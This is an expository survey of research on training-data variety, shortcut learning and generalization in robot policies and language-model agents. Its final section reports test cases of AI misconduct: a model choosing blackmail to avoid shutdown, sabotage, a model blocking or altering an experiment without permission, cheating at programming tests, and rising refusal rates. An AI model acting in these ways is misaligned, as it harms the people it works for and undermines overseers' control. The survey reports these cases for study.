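Developers who fine-tune language models make the same choices, though they seldom write them down as ranges. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The training prompts vary in tone, length and format, but all of them mention the tests. A developer who varies the tone is treating it as something that shouldn't affect the model's goal. The developer is also assuming, without training for it, that the model will write equally good programs when a prompt doesn't mention tests.

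Nothing in this training checks that assumption. If every program that passes the tests also works, then "write a program that works" and "write a program that passes the tests you can see" earn the same reward on every prompt, however many tones and formats the developer adds. Removing the mention of tests from half the prompts would vary the right feature. Those prompts should be chosen independently of the task, because if only easy tasks lost the mention of tests, the model could learn to treat easy and hard tasks differently. Even then, the two goals would earn the same reward unless a hidden grader gave low scores to programs that pass the tests without working.

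## Robot policies trained on pooled datasets

A dataset pooled from many laboratories has ranges of variation that nobody chose, unlike a randomized simulator, whose designers choose every range. Each laboratory picks its own robot, room, camera position and tasks, so these choices are correlated in the pooled data. Laboratories pool data because demonstrations are slow to collect. According to He and Xu, the roughly 130,000 demonstrations behind the RT-1 policy took 13 robots and 17 months to collect. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used pooled collection, has about a million demonstrations.

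Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, show that this kind of variety can create a shortcut. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a coke can. The spoon task comes from the Bridge dataset, while the coke task appears only in the RT-1 dataset. The policies had kept their skills but used them on the wrong task. Xing and colleagues did not identify which features of the scene caused this.

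They then produced the same kind of failure on a real arm, where they controlled the features. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When Xing and colleagues swapped the cameras, the policy often ignored the instruction and moved the bag paired with that camera in training. People watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 if the policy clearly did this, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if they couldn't tell. The average score, or shortcut degree, was 0.6, and the policy succeeded in 20% of attempts.

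### How a viewpoint comes to predict a task

The camera's position shows which batch of demonstrations an image belongs to, and the batch predicts the action, even though the position is irrelevant to which bag the robot should move.

Open X-Embodiment has the same structure on a larger scale. Most of its sources contain fewer than ten tasks, and *RoboReward* (2026) notes that a source may consist mostly of one scene and one task setup. Xing and colleagues found that the sources shared only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks. When they plotted the images by visual similarity, the sources formed separate clusters, whereas collections of ordinary photographs mixed together.

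Their mathematical model has two sources of equal size. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ the viewpoint. The entropy $H$ measures how varied each one is, so that $n$ equally likely values have an entropy of $\log_2 n$ bits. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues use a normalized version that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

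Suppose the sources share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that task and viewpoint vary independently within each source. Knowing the viewpoint then reveals the source and nothing else about the task, so $I(u,v)$ is exactly one bit. Let $C$ be the total variety within the sources, which is the sum of the four entropies (task and viewpoint, in each source). The entropy of the pooled tasks is the average of the two sources' task entropies plus one bit for which source it is, and the same goes for viewpoints. The two together come to $C/2 + 2$, which gives Proposition 3.1 of the paper:

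$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{C/2+2} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

| Tasks and viewpoints in each source | $C$ | Mutual information | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 bit | 1.0 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 16 of each | 16 | 1 bit | 0.2 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within sources weakens the correlation. It does in relative terms, but only because the denominator grows while the mutual information stays at one bit, however large $C$ becomes. With 16 tasks and 16 viewpoints in each source, a single image is still enough to rule out half of the 32 tasks. Even so, variety may make a policy less likely to depend on this cue.

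Overlap between the sources can remove it. If both sources use the same viewpoints equally often, the viewpoint reveals nothing about the source, and the mutual information is zero even if the tasks are completely different. Proposition 3.2 covers partial overlap. Let $K$ be the total probability that the two sources give to tasks and viewpoints they share, which can be anything from 0 to 4. Then

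$$\bar I(u,v) \le 1 - \frac{C}{C+4-K}.$$

With $C = 4$, this limit falls from 0.5 when nothing is shared to 0.33 when $K = 2$ and to 0 when everything is shared.

The proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both sources. Suppose both sources use both cameras and both bags, but one uses the left camera 95% of the time and the tissue bag 95% of the time, while the other has the opposite proportions. The formula gives a limit of 0 because the sources share every value, but the true mutual information between camera and bag is about 0.55 bits. Rare combinations do little to break the correlation, as when the coin is moved in only a few levels.

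### Pairing viewpoints with positions, then crossing them

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used ten tasks in which the arm puts a bowl on a plate, with the bowl starting in a different place in each task. They built two data sources, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of bowl positions. They trained each policy on both sources, then tested it with bowl positions from one and camera angles from the other.

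The experiments tested Diffusion Policy, which uses only images; MiniVLA, a small model that also reads instructions; and π0. In the most extreme conditions, where the viewpoint ranges were narrow and far apart, every policy depended completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. When the ranges were widened or moved closer together, the policies relied on the shortcut less and eventually succeeded some of the time. Adding bowl positions to each source helped the two policies that read instructions but not Diffusion Policy. Reliance on the shortcut fell before the policies began to succeed, so a policy can improve in this respect while its success rate is still zero.

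Xing and colleagues searched for the range of viewpoints where each policy's behaviour changed. Their curves therefore show that diversity and overlap can alter that behaviour, but not how often real datasets fall on either side of the change.

In another test, MiniVLA did worse with training data that was more diverse by the number of camera positions alone. It succeeded in some of the crossed tests when training used two viewpoints, with five tasks for each. When Xing and colleagues gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, its success fell to zero on the same test positions and viewpoints. This change increased the information that the viewpoint gives about the task from one bit to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, which is enough to identify the task completely.

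### Supplying the missing overlap

To repair the policy that followed the camera, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. In a separate attempt, they used an image-generation model to redraw each picture in the original demonstrations from the other camera's position.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
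| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With redrawn viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the policy still had no demonstrations of the snack bag task from the left camera. Suppose the new object made up half of each camera's demonstrations. The left camera's view would still rule out the snack bag, and the mutual information would fall only from 1 bit to 0.5. But each view would now be paired with two instructions, so the policy would have to use the instructions to fit its training data. Once it had learned to use them, it could do so for the other bags too. The third object also added demonstrations, which could account for some of the improvement, though redrawing the viewpoints helped without adding any.

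In a similar experiment with a banana and a watermelon, the sources differed in both tablecloth and camera. A program cut the objects out of the images and swapped them between scenes, which lowered the shortcut degree on the real arm from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulation, with scenes modelled on Bridge and RT-1, the same method lowered it from 1.0 to 0.68. Xing and colleagues measured only the shortcut in these tests, not how often the robot finished its task, and the real-robot results come from ten attempts per condition.

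### The same test on a newer model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent replication in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained their own model on ten LIBERO tasks, five filmed only from the left and five only from the right, then tested it with the views swapped. The model completed 68% of tasks with the original views and none with the swapped views, where its shortcut degree was 0.73. Five tasks per view did not provide enough variety to stop the model from using the view.

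They also trained the model on a large amount of extra data from other tasks, with altered viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting and camera noise. Its success with swapped views rose only to 2%, and its shortcut degree was still 0.69. Evidently, a model can be trained on a lot of visually varied data and still learn a correlation from the demonstrations for its current tasks.

The same altered data helped much more when Kim and colleagues used it to train a separate network to give a video clip the same internal description before and after such changes. They then used the network's descriptions to guide the policy's training. Success with swapped views rose to 58% and the shortcut degree fell to 0.05. On a real arm, the shortcut degree fell from 47% to zero. The full method also has the policy predict the near future, but versions without this step avoided the shortcut about as well, so the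 benefit seems to come from treating original and altered clips as equivalent. The researchers had to choose which alterations to include, and they note that the method doesn't cover shortcuts based on features such as object layout or the wording of instructions.

*Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined which feature six recent models follow when two always go together in training. In one test, the training data paired each colour with one kind of object, such as blue with stars and red with cups. The researchers then asked for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were present. All six models chose by colour more often than by object. π0.5 chose by colour in about 79% of the attempts that showed a preference. Size had the least influence in five of the six models.

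### When the scene already reveals the instruction

A policy may also ignore instructions because it hardly needs them. If a laboratory always records the same task at the same table, an image of the table is enough to predict the movements. *APT* (2026) gives a short proof. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The best possible training loss without instructions exceeds the best loss with them by

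$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v),$$

where the right-hand side is how uncertain the instruction is once the policy has seen the image. If 99% of the demonstrations at a table show one task and 1% show another, this comes to about 0.08 bits. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the policy to read.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how far a policy can get with images alone. They trained one model with instructions and one without on all four LIBERO task sets:

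| Task set | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene goes with only one task, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone, and a high score is no evidence that it understands instructions. In the Goal set, the same scene goes with many tasks, so the image isn't enough to identify the task.

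Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison on Bridge and the RT-1 recordings, the two sources in the coke can case. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, so images alone accounted for much, but not all, of the data. In a simulator with different visuals, the image-only model succeeded almost 0% of the time, while a comparable model with instructions succeeded 55% of the time. The model with instructions had clearly learned more than the shortcut, even though the shortcut was available in this data.

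Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested what ordinary models do when the scene and the instruction conflict. They trained one OpenVLA policy on all four sets, then replaced each instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. In the Goal scene, the policy carried out the new instruction 98% of the time. In the Object scenes, where the layout had always identified the task, it did so 0% of the time and did the usual task instead. Training on scenes where the instruction was needed to identify the task did not make the policy follow instructions in scenes where the layout was enough. This is a conditional policy of the kind described earlier, with the layout as the cue.

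π0.5 was less extreme. In the Object scenes it followed the new instruction in 28% of attempts, did the usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%. Other tests also find newer models repeating familiar behaviour. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes high-performing policies that make their usual grasping movement after someone has removed the target, or that move almost identically when the instruction is meaningless. Its authors caution that such examples don't establish memorization as the cause.

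But a perfectly predictive cue doesn't always become a shortcut. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal tasks with a small coloured square painted in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task. The policy could have relied on the square alone, but when the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar think the pretrained model could already use instructions well enough to fit the data, so learning a new rule based on the square would have helped little. Xing and colleagues suggest that a large visual difference between sources makes a shortcut more likely, because training picks up big differences first. Both explanations could be right, since a small square is a much weaker visual signal than a change of camera.

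### Repairing large collections

All these policies learn by imitation, so they never find out in training what happens when they choose the wrong object. In reinforcement learning they could, but only if training included situations where the viewpoint and the right task came apart. The percentages therefore don't carry over to reinforcement learning, although the need for overlap does. (A similar pattern appears in the pooled data that developers use to fine-tune language models.)

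The data in the controlled experiments was also easier to fix than a real collection, because the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and had arranged the correlations themselves. In Open X-Embodiment, some correlations arose by accident during data collection. Xing and colleagues found one source where the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, at about the same times as the task changed. In another source, the lighting changed occasionally but was unrelated to the task, so it did no harm. A curator has to tell these cases apart before deciding what to vary.

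For new data, *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) reports that matching demonstrations across different robots improves transfer more than unmatched variety does. Qi and colleagues collected demonstrations that combined a feature their models tended to neglect, such as size, with many values of the features the models favoured. When all five features varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way worked better than 800 chosen by other methods. The approach did worse than random selection in one test, where π0.5 had to learn combinations of size and verb.

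*OXE-AugE* (2025) repaints the robot in each existing recording from 16 Open X-Embodiment sources as up to nine different robots, producing over 4.4 million recordings. Sources that used different robots then overlap in how the robot looks. Each recording still has its original room and tasks, so a policy could learn to recognize the source from the room instead.

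## Language models: varied prompts and task performance

Rewording a language model's prompt is far easier than moving a robot's camera, and a model can come to depend on the wording much as robot policies came to depend on the camera. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), Aissi, Romac and colleagues measured this dependence in models with 78 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used RL fine-tuning to train each model as an agent in two text games. In BabyAI-Text the agent explores a small grid of objects, and in TWC-Medium it does household tasks that call for common sense.

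Aissi and colleagues wrote four versions of the prompt with the same information about the goal, the possible actions, the scene and the agent's belongings. Two versions list this information in different orders, one puts it in XML-style tags, and one uses ordinary prose. After training on one of the lists, two Flan-T5 models succeeded in over 90% of TWC-Medium episodes that used the same list, compared with at most 45% before training. Switching to prose lowered success by over 30% in some cases. Switching to the tagged version had a similar effect in BabyAI-Text. Aissi and colleagues call this *prompt overfitting*.

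Training on all four versions made the agents more consistent, although they didn't reach the peak performance of agents trained on a single version. Aissi and colleagues also tried a different remedy, in which the agent practised with one version only, but an extra training term pulled together the model's internal states for the same situation in different versions. They then tested both kinds of agent on a fifth version that neither had seen:

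| Model | Practice on four versions | Practice on one, with matched internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 66% | 76% |

The internal states help explain the difference. On a scale where 1 means identical, the smallest model's states had a similarity of 0.99 for different situations in the same wording, but only 0.38 for the same situation in different wordings. Training on all four versions barely changed either number, so the model behaved more consistently without treating the wordings as equivalent. Adding the extra term raised the similarity between wordings from 0.38 to 0.81. Kim and colleagues had similar success with robots when they matched original and altered video clips.

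Later work finds the same weakness. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions about images, which beats its starting model on the training template but gets much worse when the same question comes in another template. The paper also proves that two policies can earn the same training reward and still differ on unseen formats, as in the argument about the unmoved coin. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which varies the template during training on mathematics, reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 found that adding worked examples to the prompt consistently made the model perform worse.

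### Skill at other tasks

*Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* points out that most evaluations of agents trained with reinforcement learning test them in their training environment. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent in one environment and tested it in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four text environments: shopping on a website (WebShop), pushing a box to a target on a grid (Sokoban), household tasks (ALFWorld) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld). They trained for 150 steps per run and repeated each run with three random seeds.

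The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two better starting models. The first had a short period of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The second also imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Training the second model in any one environment lowered its success in all the others. Training on ALFWorld, for example, raised its success there from 21.9% to 82.5%, but lowered it from 38.3% to 30.5% in WebShop and from 18.0% to 10.0% in SciWorld.

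Some training environments harmed transfer less than others. Liu and colleagues ranked the trained agents in each unfamiliar environment and added up each agent's ranks, so a lower total means better transfer.

| Training environment | Characters per description | Steps per attempt | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
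| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that transfer is better when the training environment makes the agent process more information and plan further ahead. Realism didn't predict transfer. ALFWorld's tasks resemble SciWorld's, yet agents trained on the abstract Sokoban puzzles succeeded more often in SciWorld than agents trained on ALFWorld (13.0% vs. 10.0%). Sokoban kept its advantage over ALFWorld when they doubled the Sokoban training, so the advantage wasn't merely due to the agent having learned less.

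Four environments are very few for this kind of comparison, and many other properties could produce the same ranking. The planning measure is also crude. It counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it partly reflects how weak the starting model was. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

They then tested the first of the two properties directly, by adding irrelevant text to the descriptions in about half of the training attempts. The text might mention that a wall is blue, or that a monitor shows some random shopping page. The task, actions and reward stayed the same. These are the average success rates in the three environments that each agent had not trained in, again for the better-prepared model:

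| Trained on | Before training | Ordinary training | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The irrelevant text reduced the damage from training, but the averages stayed below their starting values. With the other starting model, the text helped in four of six combinations and hurt in two. It also made the descriptions longer and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents benefited from processing more information or from learning to ignore things that vary. Adding one fixed irrelevant passage to every description would help separate these explanations.

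Letting the agent write out its reasoning sometimes had a much larger effect. The model given demonstrations succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it trained on ALFWorld and ran with written reasoning, but in only 1.0% when it trained without it. The demonstrations also mattered. After training on Sokoban, that model's WebShop success rate fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the rate for the model without demonstrations fell from 34.4% to 15.0%.

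*Playing with Fire* also suggests that a model's ability before fine-tuning is important. It tests models on the cooperative card game Hanabi in three setups that reveal different amounts of the game state. A 4-billion-parameter model improved greatly in the setups it trained on but failed in one that required basic knowledge of the game. A 120-billion-parameter model, which played better before fine-tuning, transferred to every setup held out from its training.

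### Broken and misleading tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply domain randomization to language models that call software tools. They took 199 tasks and disturbed them in 22 ways, each with a basis in a documented failure. The disturbances fall into four groups:

- noisy text, such as typos and rewordings
- distractor tools, such as a second tool with the same name as the right one
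- misleading labels, such as a wrong tool whose name suggests that it is cheap or fast
- failing tools, where the model's first call returns an error such as a timeout

Across 21 models, noisy text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while misleading labels lowered it by about 40 and failing tools by about 30. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. When tools failed, Qwen3-32B lost 38 points and the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29.

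Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 tasks that contained disturbances from the first three groups. They left out failing tools to test whether any improvement would carry over to them. They trained the comparison model the same way on undisturbed tasks. The accuracies below are derived from the scores and losses they report.

| Test condition | Before training | Undisturbed training | Randomized training |
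|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy text | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Distractor tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading labels | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Failing tools | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Randomization helped a lot with misleading labels but made no difference with distractor tools, even though training included both. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model of this size can't distinguish tools with the same name much better than it already does. The model already handled noisy text well, so it had little room to improve there.

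Training with disturbances improved the model's performance by 8.9 points when tools failed, a disturbance absent from training. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing about 27% of the gap left by undisturbed training. But undisturbed training had made the model worse at handling failures, so a little over half of the improvement only restores what the model could do at the start.

The randomized model seems to have become more persistent. After undisturbed training, the model failed 808 of these tests, and in 380 of them it gave up without making another call. After randomized training, it failed 702 and gave up in about 240, though it made slightly more wrong calls than after undisturbed training. The benchmark gives full credit for calling the right tool again after any error, and some of the errors are authorization refusals. A developer might prefer an agent to stop and report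 such a refusal, but an agent that did so would fail the test.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning memorizes

Zhou and colleagues also tested a model of the same size trained on undisturbed tasks by supervised fine-tuning. It got 59.8% of undisturbed tasks right but only about 2% when a tool failed. Results like this have led many researchers to think that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to repeat its examples, while reinforcement learning teaches something more general.

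Chu, Zhai and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning (RL), using the same starting model and the same amount of computation for both. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to switch to "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

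| Test with the new rule | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Reinforcement learning generalized here even though the training rule never varied, but the gain in the card game was small. A checking program also helped by commenting on each answer and letting the model try again. In a separate comparison on the card game, success with the new rule rose by about 6 points when the model could have ten checks, but by only half a point with one. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rule in a model that had already had too much supervised training.

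Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, replied that the fault lay in the unvarying prompts. They trained models on Sokoban with the actions "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use numbers, letters or symbols instead. To find out why the models failed, they built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. Finally, they trained new models on examples that each used four random words for the directions, with the prompt explaining which word meant what. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

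| Training | Old words | New words | Fake test | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed words | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% |
| Answers, random words | 91% | 84–92% | 0% | 9% |
| Reasoning, fixed words | 100% | 22–80% | 3% | 28% |
| Reasoning, random words | 100% | 97–100% | 0% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 0% | 10% |

The model trained on answers with fixed words could still solve the puzzles, as its 93% score on the fake test shows, but it did not follow the instruction to use new words. Training on answers with random words fixed this completely but did not help with harder puzzles, where examples with written reasoning were more useful.

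The card game showed a similar limit. Lin and colleagues varied the value of the face cards in training but never set it above 10. Without written reasoning, the same model then succeeded 71% of the time when face cards counted as 5 and 9% of the time when they counted as 12. With reasoning, it succeeded 90% of the time even when they counted as 12.

This comparison makes supervised fine-tuning look somewhat better than it should. The reasoning examples came from a model that had learned each game by reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best version of each trained model. Their reinforcement learning also worked poorly for the other model they tried, Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

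Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some apparent failures to generalize come from stopping training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked mathematics solutions and tested it on other subjects. After one pass through the examples, the model transferred poorly, as in earlier studies. Over eight passes, several scores fell and then recovered, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions ended at 63%, up from 44% before training. However, the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests. Training on a dataset of lower-quality solutions reduced science accuracy to 38%. More variety wasn't always better. With the same number of training steps, accuracy was 60% after eight passes through 2,500 examples and 47% after one pass through 20,000.

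Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning usually don't get the same amount of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight responses to each mathematics question for reinforcement learning, but normally only one for supervised fine-tuning. When they supplied about 138,000 responses, including wrong ones, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on subjects other than mathematics. This seems to be partly because the larger datasets contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem. The best mixture of responses did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore pass on what reinforcement learning discovers, but this doesn't show that it would discover as much by itself.

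On a fair reading of the dispute, supervised fine-tuning on narrow examples teaches narrow habits, and better data removes much of the difference. The habits can be hard to notice. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B to imitate recorded attempts at ALFWorld, which raised its score from 50.5 to 55. When they replaced the action names with synonyms, the trained model scored 44 and the original model scored 49. AgentLM-14B, another model trained on recorded attempts, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 in WebShop after the same kind of change. The prompt still described every action, but agents trained this way may keep using the old names.

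### Tests that could reveal a proxy goal

Nearly all these experiments test whether a model still succeeds at its task after some feature of the context changes. Like a test that leaves the coin in its usual place, such a test can't detect a proxy goal that still gets a full score. One example is buying the first search result in a version of WebShop where the right product always comes first.

Lin and colleagues' fake test is an exception because a model earns opposite scores for following the stated rule and for repeating the old words, so its score shows which it does. Their remedy also goes much further than moving a few coins, because it uses random words in every example. A model that stuck to "up" and "down" would have been wrong almost every time.

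Zhou and colleagues' misleading labels also help distinguish models that choose tools by name from those that don't, because a model that relies on names will often pick the wrong tool. In one experiment, training only on noisy text and distractor tools raised accuracy on misleading labels from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the researchers knowing about this shortcut and including misleading labels in the training data.

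## Language models: varied contexts and aligned conduct

Developers want good conduct, as well as skill, to carry over to contexts that training never covered. In 2025, Anthropic found a failure of this kind in its model Claude Opus 4. In a fictional test, the model works as an email agent, learns that it is about to be shut down, and finds personal information it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible. It chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026).

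Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer post also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly blame a gap in the training contexts. At the time, nearly all of Claude's training in good conduct was ordinary chat without tools. They think a model in a situation this training doesn't cover falls back on what it learned from predicting text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

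### Tools that the model never needs

To test whether more varied contexts would help, Kutasov and colleagues took the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4 and trained it with reinforcement learning on several mixtures of safety tasks. The simple tasks covered many topics, but most contained only a harmful request, or an attempt to trick the model into helping, with little or no system prompt. For the varied tasks, the researchers kept the user's message and added tool descriptions and a longer system prompt. Some of these prompts described a situation in which helping would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful, and the model was always talking to a human user, so even the varied tasks were quite unlike the blackmail test.

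Adding the varied tasks made the model improve faster on tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The post's results section calls this gain "small but significant", while its introduction says that training on the varied tasks "substantially reduced" misconduct. Both could be true if the training as a whole greatly reduced misconduct and the variety only sped this up. The smaller claim is the relevant one for judging variety because it compares training with and without the varied tasks.

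Unused tools could matter because the original safety tasks never included any. A model could have learned to be careful only when it has no tools, and the varied tasks would penalize that rule. But the varied tasks also made training more like the tests, in which the model uses tools. The benefit may therefore come from varying one important feature rather than from variety in general. The researchers also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

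### Better responses in the same scenarios

Changing the example responses had a much larger effect. Kutasov and colleagues wrote scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Each scenario gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well.

For another dataset, they generated the responses with an extra system prompt, which they removed before training. The prompt told the model, for example, to think carefully about its role and avoid deception. The responses still showed good conduct, but more of them discussed the model's ethics and values.

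A third dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. These conversations differ greatly from the tests because the model has no opportunity to blackmail or sabotage anyone. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
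| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% must come mainly from the responses, because the scenarios were of the same kind and the model behaved well in both datasets. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, since repeating some comparisons with 8,000 examples per dataset gave similar results.

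The different context of the advice conversations was of little use without good responses. Claude had revised every response in them to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely below the 22% seen with no extra training. Leaving out a similar revision of the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

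### Good scores near the training data

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on scenarios like the tests.

The two models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The experimental versions of Sonnet 4 provide better evidence. On a broader automated assessment of conduct, the version trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall than the versions trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of similar scenarios. The original tests alone showed almost no difference between the advice version and the 85-million-token version.

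Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail test, but it misbehaves in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new situations in which recent models behave badly. In one, a fictional AI laboratory tells a model to run an experiment that the model has already objected to. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team what it had done. The researchers developed this scenario partly by trying versions of it on Opus 4.5, so the rate doesn't indicate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

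### Twelve subjects, or only one

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether rewarding good conduct in a small part of a model's training would improve its behaviour elsewhere. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, and had a language model write conversations that called for these traits in 12 subject areas, from law to creative writing. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. A good response avoids updating all the robots for the sake of appearance.

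Each conversation came with criteria for scoring responses. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which included tests of deception, cheating at programming and medical advice. It improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on 3, in the statistical sense. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

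They then repeated the training with only health conversations in the 5%. This model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. One of these tests gives the model programming problems it can pass only by cheating. The score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although the added data contained no programming. Conversely, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests.

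Another control kept the conversations from all 12 subjects but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the chosen traits. Rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven of ten representative tests, but this control did not significantly improve any, so the varied conversations were not enough by themselves.

As in the example of the engineer who misses subtle bugs, a situation that distinguishes the intended goal from other goals helps only if the reward is correct there. Suppose a user describes itchy eyes and demands a definite diagnosis. If pleasing the user earns more reward than honesty, adding more such conversations could strengthen the wrong goal.

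Along with the improvement, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. But its advantage nearly disappeared on a test for scheming, and it scored slightly lower on a test for deception in its written reasoning. More frequent refusals could explain much of the gain on such tests.

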